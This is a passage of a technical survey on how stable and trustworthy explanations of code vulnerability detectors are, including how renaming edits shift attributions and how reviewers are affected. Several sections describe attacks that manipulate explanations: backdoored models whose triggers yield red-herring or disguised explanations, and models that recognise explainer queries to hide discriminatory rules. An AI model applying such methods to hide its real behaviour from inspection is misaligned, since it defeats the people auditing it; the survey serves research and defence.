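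Suppose that either of two statements is enough for a detector to call a function vulnerable. GNNExplainer's size penalty discourages keeping both, so there are two equally good masks, each keeping one statement. Which one the search finds depends on the random starting values and on small differences between the statements' vectors. Renaming a variable changes those vectors and can lead the search to the other mask. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026), a paper on attribution for networks of physical devices, describes the same process, in which a small change in the input shifts the optimisation landscape and the search ends in a different local optimum. The paper's tests added increasing noise but did not involve edits to code. As the noise increased, GNNExplainer's explanations deteriorated faster and varied more than those of the paper's own method.

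Random sampling adds its own variance. Suppose LIME drops each token with probability ½ and, for simplicity, weights all copies equally instead of giving nearby ones extra weight. The standard error of a token's weight is then about 2σ/√M, where M is the number of samples and σ is the standard deviation of the linear model's residuals. With σ = 0.1 and M = 500, the standard error is about 0.009. Two tokens with true weights of 0.050 and 0.045 could easily swap ranks between runs, and halving the error would take four times as many samples.

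Li and colleagues blame this randomness for the poor results of LIME and LEMNA in their own renaming and restyling tests, where both did only slightly better than picking features at random. But the method of Zou and colleagues, which also treats each program separately, did several times better on the same programs, so separate treatment cannot be the whole explanation.

A shared explainer such as PGExplainer is not fully immune to small edits either. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), an earlier attack called GNNEF drastically altered the output of both PGExplainer and GNNExplainer by making minor edits to a graph that did not change the predictions.

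### Asking the classifier about things that are not programs

LIME, SHAP and deletion methods all work by removing parts of a program and measuring how the classifier's score changes. Removing the name from `cin >> buf;` leaves `cin >> ;`, which does not compile and probably resembles nothing in the training data. If the score falls, the name may have been important, or the score may have fallen only because the input is strange.

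Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the images, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

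They therefore recommend retraining the classifier before judging an explanation by deletion, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain). In a constructed example with 16 features, only four carry information about the label, and a deliberately wrong ranking puts the 12 useless ones on top. Deleting the top-ranked features quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy if it isn't retrained, so the wrong ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy holds until the deletions reach the four informative features.

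However, because ROAR retrains, it tests which features carry information that a new network could use, while an explanation is supposed to concern the original network. In this example, all 16 features share a noise term, and the original model can use the 12 "useless" features to cancel it, so deleting them removes something that model did use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test is biased towards blurry attributions.

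For code, Li and colleagues found a smaller effect when they randomly removed between one-eighth and seven-eighths of the features and compared the original classifier with a retrained one. Accuracy differed by an average of 9.9 points for DL-CAIS, the authorship classifier, and 1.7 points for TBCNN. The gap was wider when they kept only the ten features marked by Zou and colleagues' explainer. DL-CAIS then gave its original label for 33% of programs, while an approximator, a second network trained on such reduced inputs, matched that label for 70%. Some of this difference may come from information that the approximator learned to use and DL-CAIS did not.

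An explainer that deletes tokens relies on the classifier's scores for the remaining fragments, but training hardly constrains scores on such broken code. Nothing in the training makes the scores for a program's fragments agree with those for the fragments of its renamed copy. The two explanations can therefore differ even when the classifier treats both complete programs alike.

### The classifier may really have changed its reasons

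The causes so far all concern the explainer, but the classifier can also be a cause. If it relies on variable names, renaming the variables changes the information it uses.

Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, tested five vulnerability detectors for spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but are unrelated to the flaw. They trained the detectors on 366,419 functions from SARD and then edited the code without touching the flaws. LineVul, a transformer, and SySeVR, a recurrent network, read tokens, so the team renamed identifiers and changed the indentation. DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA read graphs, so the team added either an empty print statement, `printf("");`, or a branch that can never run, `if(0==1) return;`, at the start of each function. The table gives the change in points.

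| Edit | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename identifiers | LineVul | −67.7 | −0.4 |
| Rename identifiers | SySeVR | −6.7 | −10.4 |
| Change indentation | LineVul | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Change indentation | SySeVR | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Add empty print | DeepWukong | −3.9 | −0.7 |
| Add empty print | ReVeal | −3.4 | −18.4 |
| Add empty print | DeepDFA | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Add dead branch | DeepWukong | −1.1 | −29.0 |
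| Add dead branch | ReVeal | −3.9 | −21.4 |
| Add dead branch | DeepDFA | +0.1 | 0.0 |

LineVul still detected the vulnerable functions after the renaming, but its precision fell sharply, so it must have begun to flag many safe ones. SySeVR replaces names with placeholders before it processes the code, which probably explains why its precision fell much less.

Training data can explain why the dead branch has an effect. Das and colleagues found that in 326 of SARD's source files, the repaired code contains an impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`. A detector trained on these files can learn that a dead branch is a sign of a repair, and it will then label a vulnerable function safe if it contains one. DeepDFA uses only data flow, which neither the print statement nor the dead branch changes, and the edits hardly affected it.

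Das and colleagues also removed the flaws, for example by enlarging a buffer to fit the data copied into it. The detectors still labelled the code vulnerable in about 84% of cases, and LineVul's label never changed, so for most of these programs the label did not depend on the flaw. SARD contains many synthetic programs, which may make such shortcuts easier to learn. However, the print statement and the dead branch had much the same effect on ReVeal with code from two real projects, FFmpeg and QEMU.

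Which edits matter most varies between studies. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) applied four harmless edits to a different dataset, MegaVul, and found that renaming all identifiers affected predictions the most. It affected graph-based models badly, and models that read code as a sequence less so. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that code language models often rely on punctuation or formatting, but the indentation test had almost no effect on LineVul or SySeVR.

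Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families to detect vulnerabilities. The models scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions, but raised many false alarms when they were patched versions of the vulnerable code. Meaning-preserving edits also made their predictions worse. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced these problems but lowered recall.

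All of these studies count changed labels, whereas explanation robustness concerns programs whose label stays the same after an edit. It is still fairly safe to infer that if renaming flips many labels, it has probably also changed the grounds for some of the labels it did not flip. *Coca* (2024), a paper on making GNN detectors easier to explain, bluntly concludes that explanations of such weakly robust detectors "just reveal spurious correlations".

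### When robustness and fidelity conflict

A hypothetical detector adds 0.5 to a program's score if a variable is called `buf` and 0.4 if the program reads input without a length limit, and it reports a vulnerability when the score exceeds 0.3. The original buffer program scores 0.9, and the name contributes most. After someone renames `buf` to `data`, the score is 0.4, all from the unlimited read. The detector still reports a vulnerability, but a faithful explainer must rank the name first for the original and the read first for the renamed copy. An explainer that ranked the read first both times would be more robust and would point at the real flaw, but it would be wrong about what contributed most to the original's score, and the developer would not learn that the detector's score depends on the variable's name.

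*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) likewise traces some unstable explanations to the model rather than the explainer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that robustness should help uncover a faithful interpretation, because without it the same behaviour can have many competing explanations. That seems right for a classifier that treats equivalent programs alike. But for the detector influenced by `buf`, requiring robust explanations would favour an explainer that hides this influence.

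Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should be faithful to. Sarpong and Commey say that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed", and see the real tension as between fidelity at one input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. For example, the gradient of the max function at (1.00, 0.99) is (1, 0), which predicts the effect of very small steps exactly. For steps of 0.1 up or down in either feature, an even split of (½, ½) is both more stable and more accurate, with squared errors over the four steps adding up to 0.0082, compared with 0.0162 for the gradient.

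*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents and tests a method for stabilising attributions. The method slightly lowered the fidelity of some explainers on the usual measures but raised it on measures that average over noisy inputs. For code, the natural inputs to average over are a program's equivalent versions. The averaged explanation would describe how the classifier treats the program in general, but someone who wants to know why a particular file was flagged may need an explanation of that file alone.

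### Telling a faulty explainer from a faulty classifier

A changed explanation does not by itself show whether the model or the attribution method is responsible. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) calls it a trap to assume that the method is unreliable when the model's reasoning may have changed, and suggests testing explainers on models made more robust to such changes.

An even cleaner control is a classifier whose output cannot change under the edit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) sets out the principle that if a network is built so that a transformation doesn't affect its output, its explanations should either stay the same or transform along with the input. For code, a suitable edit is swapping two independent statements. This leaves the program dependence graph unchanged except for the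 order in which the nodes are listed, so a GNN that takes only this graph as input gives the same output. Each statement should keep its score when it moves to its new line. Any other change in the scores, beyond the variation between reruns, comes from the explainer.

Passing this test doesn't clear an explainer for renaming, since most classifiers can react to names. A test for that case could run as follows:

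1. Rename the variables, keep the programs whose label survives, and match the lines of the two versions. Call the lines marked only in the original A, and those marked only in the renamed copy B.
2. In the original, alter the lines in A and measure how far the score falls. Then restore them and do the same for B.
3. Repeat both measurements in the renamed copy.

If A matters more in the original and B matters more in the copy, the classifier relied on different lines in each version and the explanations correctly show the change. If the same lines matter more in both versions, at least one explanation is wrong. If A and B matter equally, either may be enough to produce the prediction, just as either input determines max(x₁, x₂) when the two are equal, and an explanation that lists only one of them will always be unstable.

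The altered code should still be valid, or the test would again have the problem of strange inputs. As an extension of FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues suggest replacements such as a minimal repair in place of a buggy statement, or an equivalent paraphrase. Here, the repair would test whether the flaw matters, while the paraphrase would test the effect of the wording.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) offers a check that takes less work. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal vectors or its output. If the explanation changes a lot while the internal vectors barely change, the explainer may be at fault. This is only a rough guide, because in the max example a tiny shift reverses the gradient, and the gradient is computed correctly both times.

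Whichever test is used, results for one explainer on one classifier may not hold for other pairings. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three networks that classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. Explanations from LayerCAM were most stable for InceptionV3, while those from Grad-CAM++ were most stable for DenseNet201. The pairing also matters for code classifiers. When Li and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers of DL-CAIS with convolutional ones, accuracy rose only from 88% to 91%, but the average Jaccard overlap between LIME's explanations of original and edited programs rose from 0.06 to 0.27.

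### Edits that change what there is to mark

Renaming changes the contents of the nodes in a program's graph but not the graph's structure. Inserting, deleting or splitting statements changes the list of things an explainer can mark, and this alone can alter the explanation.

The effect of a harmless edit depends on which graph the classifier takes as input. An empty print statement adds nodes to ReVeal's graph, which includes the syntax tree. DeepWukong's graph records control and data dependences. The print statement adds neither, and DeepWukong's recall fell by less than a point. A dead branch adds a control dependence, and with that edit DeepWukong's recall fell by 29 points.

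Adding a node can change the scores of existing nodes in two ways. First, in a GNN, it changes the vectors of neighbouring statements. Second, if the attributions must add up to a fixed total, as they do for Integrated Gradients, any attribution given to the new node must come from the others unless the classifier's score also rises. An inserted line can therefore push a relevant line out of the top k even if the classifier still relies on it as much as before.

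Sometimes an explanation only appears to change. Suppose an explainer marks four lines, one of them the header of a `for` loop. Rewriting the loop as a `while` loop splits the header into three statements that set, test and increase the counter. If the explainer now marks these three statements and the other three original lines, it still marks the same code. But a line-by-line comparison finds only three lines shared between the old list of four and the new list of six, a Dice overlap of 0.6. Matching the three statements to the old header raises the overlap to 1.

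## Deliberate manipulation of explanations

Hu and colleagues did not choose their new variable names to change the explanation, but a contributor who wanted to hide a flaw from reviewers could. A vendor could also alter a detector so that its explanations look reasonable. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on classifiers of images, tables, time series and graphs. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack that optimises source code edits to change a code classifier's explanations, so the risk for code is still partly inferred.

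### The attacker's problem

Let f(x) be the label of an input x, g(x) its explanation, and D a measure of how much two explanations differ. Let S(x) be the set of altered inputs that would pass unnoticed. An untargeted attack looks for the x′ in S(x) that solves

maximise D(g(x), g(x′)) subject to f(x′) = f(x)

A targeted attack instead minimises D(g(x′), t), where t is an explanation the attacker picked in advance, such as one that marks only a harmless logging line.

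Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set out the untargeted problem for images. Their S(x) contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. They tried attacks with three goals: lowering the scores of the k features that originally ranked highest, moving the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible, and concentrating the scores in a region the attacker chose.

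Some attackers can only alter the input, while others control the model and can retrain it or plant a trigger in it. A model's owner can also make it respond differently to the artificial inputs that some explainers use. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and lists ten common forms of attack, including poisoned training data.

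### Changing the input

Ghorbani and colleagues tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that an image network had classified correctly. When they changed every pixel by 8 brightness levels, up or down at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, so the explanations were fragile even without an attacker. Optimised changes of the same size altered the explanations far more. In one targeted example, the network still labelled a picture of a trailer truck correctly, but all three methods now highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

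Keeping the label fixed did little to limit the attacker. In a single-layer network, the change that most affects the gradient also most affects the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these can be different changes in deeper networks, so an attacker can alter the explanation without changing the label. They attribute the problem to the network, because the gradients were correct for both images.

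Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, reversed the goal with ADV², an attack that changes the label and keeps the original explanation. This matters where people rely on odd-looking explanations to spot tampered inputs. The attacker minimises the sum of two penalties, one for missing the chosen label and one for departing from the chosen explanation, while keeping the change to the image small.

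They attacked four explainers on two image networks, using 1,000 photographs, and made the networks output the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases. They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the areas marked before and after the attack. For Mask, which fits a new mask to every image much as GNNExplainer does for graphs, the overlap was 0.65, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary attack that ignores the explanation. For RTS, which trains one network to explain all images, as PGExplainer does for graphs, the overlap was 0.93, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary attack. Training a shared explainer therefore gave no protection here, although its maps are nearly black and white, which may make a high overlap easier to reach. On a skin cancer classifier, the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers.

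Zhang and colleagues attribute these attacks to the explainer describing only part of what drives the classifier's prediction. An attacker can adjust the rest to change the label without changing the part described. They also found that an input built to fool one type of explainer often failed to fool another.

An attacker's control over explanations varies considerably. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary attribution maps with almost no change in the prediction, but "arbitrary" looks too strong for some explainers. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), an attack designed to preserve the explanation changed the labels of heart recordings in about 95% of cases. It scored 0.713 against one explainer but only 0.419 against an earlier version of the same explainer, where 1 means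 that the new explanation ranks the originally marked points first. Integrated Gradients was again harder to control.

Most of these attacks need the network's weights and many rounds of optimisation. The eXIAA attack (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the model's predictions and explanations, and it works in one step. It takes a picture from the class that the model ranked second and faintly blends that picture's most important features into the original.

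They measured the change as the total difference between the two explanations divided by the size of the original one, which can exceed 100%. As a baseline, they added random noise instead. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, one of the three explainers they tested, when the second picture contributed 6% of each altered value:

| Network | Share of important features blended in | Change, eXIAA | Change, noise | Shift in confidence, eXIAA | Shift in confidence, noise |
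|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 0.75% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 79.5% | 66.0% | 4.47% | 1.79% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 0.76% | 0.12% |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 0.46% |
| ViT-B16 | 40% | 144.3% | 82.1% | 4.26% | 0.91% |

Pesce and colleagues conclude that their attack changes explanations clearly more than noise does. Their results support this for ViT-B16, a transformer, where the attack changed explanations about twice as much as noise. On ResNet-18, the attack had the larger effect only when it blended in many features, and with few features noise changed the explanations slightly more. Much of the damage to ResNet-18's explanations therefore came simply from disturbing the image.

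*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends input attacks to newer models that link images to text, such as CLIP. It manipulates the models' explanations while preserving their predictions.

### Changing the model

An attacker who controls the model can change the explanations for many inputs at once. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) describes how Heo and colleagues did this in 2019. They manipulated an image network so that the explanations of two classes were swapped, or so that explanations differed greatly from the original ones, while accuracy stayed high. Checking only the model's accuracy would therefore not reveal the manipulation.

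A backdoor is harder to notice because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) considers users who download a tampered model. It also demonstrates the reverse, where the model gives valid explanations only for inputs that carry a secret key. None of the backdoor defences tested in the paper succeeded.

Noppel and colleagues combined a trigger for the explanation with a trigger for the label. They fine-tuned a working model on clean and triggered inputs to minimise

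(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · D(g(x), rₓ)

Here rₓ is the explanation that the attacker wants for input x, and λ sets how much the explanation counts relative to the label. For clean inputs, rₓ is simply what the original model would have given, so the tampered model looks normal in everyday use. For triggered inputs, the attacker has three options:

- **Fooling:** keep the correct label and show a chosen explanation.
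- **Red herring:** change the label and point the explanation at something harmless.
- **Full disguise:** change the label and keep the original explanation.

The attacks worked on explainers that use gradients, explainers that use the activations of late layers, and explainers that pass relevance back through the network. A single model could hold several triggers, each producing its own explanation. Full disguise also defeated defences that look for backdoors by inspecting explanations.

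Most of these tests used images, but one used an Android malware classifier, which is the closest any of this work comes to programs. The trigger made the model label malware as benign and highlight benign features, regardless of the app's malicious features. Noppel and colleagues chose the red herring attack because full disguise would be pointless here. Full disguise would label the app benign but still give an explanation that lists its malicious features.

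The same reasoning applies to a vulnerability detector. An attacker who can change the label from "vulnerable" to "safe" would also want the explanation to stop marking the overflow, though this hardly matters if reviewers never open the explanations of safe files. Changing only which lines the explanation marks makes more sense when the label is hard to change, because a reviewer who sees a warning attached to a harmless line may dismiss it as a false alarm.

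### Recognising the explainer's test inputs

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues used this difference in 2020 to hide discrimination, building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the explainer's copies.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reuses their set-up. Each underlying model is a simple rule that uses only one sensitive feature, which is race in the datasets on reoffending and on crime in communities, and gender in the dataset on credit. The attacker adapts each model to the way LIME or SHAP alters its inputs, so that the explainer attributes the decisions to an irrelevant "foil" feature while decisions about real people still depend on race or gender. There are five experiments for each explainer.

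Code may be an easier target for this trick than a table of personal data. A table row with a few altered values can still describe a plausible person, but a program with random tokens missing usually doesn't parse. If LIME drops each token of a 20-token snippet with probability ½, the chance that a copy keeps all of them is about one in a million. Some incomplete copies will still be valid code, but a model with a built-in syntax check could detect most of LIME's queries and apply a decoy rule to them. The trick would not work against plain gradients, which are computed only at the real program. This is all extrapolation, because the published experiments used tables.

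### Changing edges in a graph

Graph explainers matter more directly for code because several vulnerability detectors represent programs as graphs. Li (2025), in *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, presents GXAttack, which adds or removes a few edges to change PGExplainer's explanation without changing the classifier's prediction. The attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer. Because an edge is either present or absent, gradients cannot adjust it gradually. GXAttack therefore gives each possible change a probability, adjusts the probabilities with gradients, and samples actual changes at the end.

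The tests used artificial graphs in which the correct explanation of each node's label is known. Accuracy here means the Jaccard overlap between the marked edges and the correct ones. On a dataset with about 300 nodes and 970 edges, it was 0.641 before any change. Afterwards it was:

| Change to the graph | Edges changed | Accuracy afterwards | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% |
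| Random flips | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% |

Across all seven datasets, GXAttack lowered explanation accuracy by 0.09 to 0.27 and changed almost no predicted labels. The random flips had almost no effect, but they are a weak comparison because most probably landed far from the node being explained.

Li sets the rewiring results aside because too many labels changed, but they deserve more attention. Random changes in the right place damaged the explanations more than the optimised attack did, including for nodes that kept their label. Even if accuracy was zero for every node whose label changed, the other 80% could average at most 0.045 / 0.801, or about 0.06. Part of the damage may be an artefact, because rewiring can delete the edges that make up the correct explanation. The optimised attack clearly needed only about a third as many changes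 and kept labels stable.

The choice of D also matters. Cosine similarity compares all the edge scores at once, and by this measure explanations on this dataset stayed closer to the original after GXAttack (0.975) than after random flips (0.945). The random flips apparently changed many scores that were irrelevant to the answer, whereas GXAttack changed fewer scores, including those of the important edges.

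The altered graphs also reduced the accuracy of explainers that the attack had not targeted. In one run on the same dataset, accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.397 for GNNExplainer, from 0.713 to 0.394 for GNN-LRP and from 0.532 to 0.375 for SubgraphX. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack transferred poorly between image explainers. One possible reason is that their attack had to reproduce a specific explanation, while GXAttack only had to make one less accurate. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) achieved a similar goal with less access, since its attacker knows only the quantity that the explainer optimises and the edges that it marks.

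GXAttack can connect any two nodes in a graph, but a programmer can't add edges so freely. Adding a data flow edge to a program means making one statement use a value from another, which may change what the program does. The attack therefore shows that graph explainers have a weakness, but not that someone could exploit it while keeping the code working.

### What is different about code

For images, S(x) is a continuous region around the original, and the attacker can move through it in tiny steps. For code, S(x) is a set of separate programs, each of which must compile, behave like the original and contain nothing that would draw a reviewer's attention. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) notes that the usual technique of adding noise therefore does not carry over to code. A gradient can indicate how to change a token's vector, but the new vector will almost never be that of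 an actual token.

Despite these obstacles, attacks can change the labels that code classifiers predict. The same paper describes a method that uses gradients to choose which variable to rename and then searches among real names. The Technion, whose researchers developed the method, reports that it changed the prediction in 94% of cases and produced a label of the attacker's choice in 89%, typically with two to four renamings. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that existing attacks could succeed even when limited to renaming one identifier. For vulnerability detection, changing names in `if` statements, method declarations and `for` loops had the most effect.

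Attackers can also work without gradients. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) treats the attack as a game against the classifier and uses tree search to chain together behaviour-preserving rewrites until the classifier attributes the program to a different author. The same search could presumably target explanations instead, by scoring each rewrite by how much it changes the explanation.

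Code also differs from images in what counts as a small edit. Readers can see a renamed variable but not a slight change to a pixel, so an edit to code has to look ordinary. This requirement may be easier to meet, because reviewers of a new file have no earlier version to compare it with. The attacker can choose among all natural-looking ways to write the program, including many that differ from each other in every line.

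Attacks on the model face even fewer obstacles. A network's weights are continuous even when its inputs are not, so Noppel and colleagues' fine-tuning method should work much the same way on a code classifier. It would need a trigger that doesn't change the program's behaviour, and such triggers exist. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapts them to each program to make them harder to detect, and *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) uses equivalent rewrites of the code. Both target the model's output, and nobody appears to have used such a trigger to produce a chosen explanation.

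Research on the security of code models has concentrated on predictions. The attacks on code classifiers that *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes try to change the model's output, and *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) defines robustness as keeping predictions correct. In *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025), the attacker uses explanations to help choose which parts of a compiled program to alter so that the model's prediction is wrong.

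### The average edit and the worst edit

The studies of code in which the label stays fixed, such as that of Hu and colleagues, apply edits without looking at the explanation first. They estimate average robustness, the mean overlap between g(x) and g(x′) over the edits that someone happened to make. An attacker cares about worst-case robustness:

min overlap(g(x), g(x′)) over all x′ in S(x) with f(x′) = f(x)

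PGExplainer's overlap after renaming averages about 60%, so its worst-case overlap for those functions can be no higher than that and could be far lower.

The two numbers can differ widely. A function with ten variables and 20 plausible new names for each has about ten trillion possible renamings. If one in a thousand of them keeps the label and pushes the flawed line out of the top-k features, a tester who tries four random renamings has a 0.4% chance of finding one, and such renamings would barely change the average overlap. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. At the speeds that Li and colleagues measured on DL-CAIS, 3,000 tries would take about five seconds with their trained explainer and about two days with LIME, so the speed that makes trained explainers convenient for reviewers would also help an attacker.

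Even a successful attack does not establish the worst case, because a better attack might change the explanation more. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this point in a study of text, which paraphrases the input of language models and compares the 20 strongest internal features before and after. It notes that the overlap after an attack is only an upper bound on the lowest possible overlap.

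A lower bound on the worst-case overlap requires either a proof that covers every edit in S(x) or a set small enough to check in full. VulDeePecker's network receives placeholders instead of variable names, so the worst-case overlap under renaming is exactly 1 for an explainer without random sampling, such as Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline. This guarantee does not extend to attacks that reorder statements or insert dead code.

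## What misleading explanations do to people who review code

A reviewer who receives an alarm has to decide whether it is real, find the flaw and repair it. An explanation that highlights the wrong lines can interfere with any of these steps, whether the cause is an attacker, a renamed variable or a detector that learned the wrong patterns. The reviewer sees only a few highlighted lines and usually can't tell why they were highlighted.

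### One flaw and two sets of marks

A short C++ function that Cheng and colleagues take from SARD shows what can go wrong:

| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 3–5 | allocate a 50-character buffer, `data`, and fill it with 49 letters and an end marker |
| 6–8 | do the same for a 100-character buffer, `dest`, with 99 letters |
| 9 | copy as many characters from `data` to `dest` as `dest` has letters |
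| 10 | write the end marker of `dest` again |
| 11 | print `dest` |

Line 9 reads 99 characters from a buffer of 50, so it also copies 49 characters of whatever comes next in memory. Suppose a detector flags this function and an explainer marks lines 3, 6 and 9. The reviewer sees both buffer sizes and the copy, and will probably notice the mismatch. Now suppose someone renames the variables and the explainer marks lines 8, 10 and 11 instead. (Both sets of marks are invented for this example.)

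The new marks draw attention to the end marker. The reviewer checks whether it fits inside `dest`, finds that it does, and may dismiss a correct alarm because its explanation looks absurd. A more cautious reviewer might leave extra room by doubling both `dest` and the text that fills it. Line 9 would then copy 199 characters, and the over-read would grow from 49 characters to 149.

An explanation can mislead reviewers even when it highlights the right lines. Highlighting lines 3, 6 and 9 suggests that the detector compared the two buffer sizes. If it relied on a variable name instead, the alarm is still correct, but the reviewer trusts it for the wrong reason and may then assume that the next function is safe because the detector doesn't flag it.

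A detector may still flag code after a correct repair. The standard fix enlarges `data`, but shrinking `dest` or copying fewer characters on line 9 works just as well. The seven detectors that Cheng and colleagues tested recognised only 10% to 32% of such alternative repairs as safe. A developer who sees the warning again might undo a correct repair.

### How often explanations find the flaw without an attacker

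Cheng and colleagues tested five explainers on four graph-based detectors and five on three token-based ones. They measured what share of the flaw-related code each explanation covers:

coverage = |marked ∩ flaw-related| / |flaw-related|

They calculated this separately for the lines that trigger the flaw (line 9 in the example) and the lines that the standard fix changes (lines 3–5). For comparison, they calculated the coverage of random marks and the highest coverage possible with the same number of marks.

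ReVeal flagged two functions that contained real flaws. One, in the network tool tcpdump, had a faulty bounds check, and the other, in the download tool curl, had an off-by-one length calculation. None of the five graph explainers marked the faulty line in either function, and their explanations differed widely.

High fidelity did not prevent this. The table shows LIME's results when it marks seven tokens. Fidelity here is the average drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability when those tokens are altered, and coverage is measured against the code that the fix changes.

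| Detector | Dataset | Fidelity | Coverage | Random marks | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM | SARD | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR | SARD | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| VulDeePecker | SARD | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM | Big-Vul | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR | Big-Vul | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| VulDeePecker | Big-Vul | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

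On SARD, LIME clearly found tokens that mattered to SySeVR, but those tokens covered little more of the fix than random ones would. On real code from Big-Vul, LIME did no better than chance for two of the three detectors. Of the five graph explainers, GradCAM covered about 80% of the triggering lines for DeepWukong, but the other four mostly did worse than random marking at finding them.

One reason is that line 9 of the example is identical in the flawed and repaired versions, so it gives little help to a detector trained to tell them apart. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by retraining ReVeal on pairs of functions that differed mainly in the lines of the fix. GradCAM's seven marks then covered 68% of the fix lines, up from 40%, but only 40% of the triggering lines, down from 61%. A reviewer needs the triggering lines to understand the alarm and the fix lines to repair the code.

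The coverage figures somewhat understate how good the marks are. In the example, marks on lines 6–8 would not count, although shrinking `dest` is a valid repair, and Big-Vul's labels contain errors. But random marks are scored the same way, so the comparison with chance still holds.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. This is right when the explanations are used to find flaws, but too strong when they are used to check the detector. In the same study, 43% to 90% of the small random program changes that flipped a detector's label touched no flaw-related code. An explanation that reveals such a weakness helps someone decide whether to deploy the detector, even if it doesn't help them find the bug.

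### What is known about human readers

In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) describe when an attack can succeed even though a person sees the input, the label and the explanation. In one example, a bank's model correctly rejects a loan application but the explanation gives the wrong reason, so the applicant fixes the wrong problem. In what they call a human error confirmation attack, the model's output confirms a mistake that an expert has already made.

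How convincing a misleading explanation must be depends on the reader. Almost any explanation can fool a novice. To fool someone with moderate knowledge, it has to fit what they can see in the input or what they know about the predicted class. Vadillo and colleagues assume that an expert will, by definition, notice a wrong label or explanation, and so can be misled only on ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph of two objects where the explanation highlights the less important one.

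This assumption seems optimistic for code, because a reviewer who could always spot the flaw would not need a detector. Ambiguity is also common in code, since a long function may contain several calls that look risky, only one of which is faulty. The framework is conceptual, however, and was not tested on people.

The closest experiments gave developers reviews written by a language model. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from a GPT-4 review kept an average of 89% of the issues it raised. They concentrated on the places the review highlighted and may have overlooked others. They saved no time, because they had to check the comments, and they were no more confident in the result. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that these expert developers found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

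If highlights steer attention even when nobody has tampered with them, misplaced ones could presumably steer it away from a flaw. Many of the issues may have been real, though, so the 89% does not show blind trust. Developers in ordinary work are more selective. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an automated review tool in industry, found that developers did not act on 26.2% of the tool's comments. One respondent feared that reviewers would assume the bot would have mentioned any other problem.

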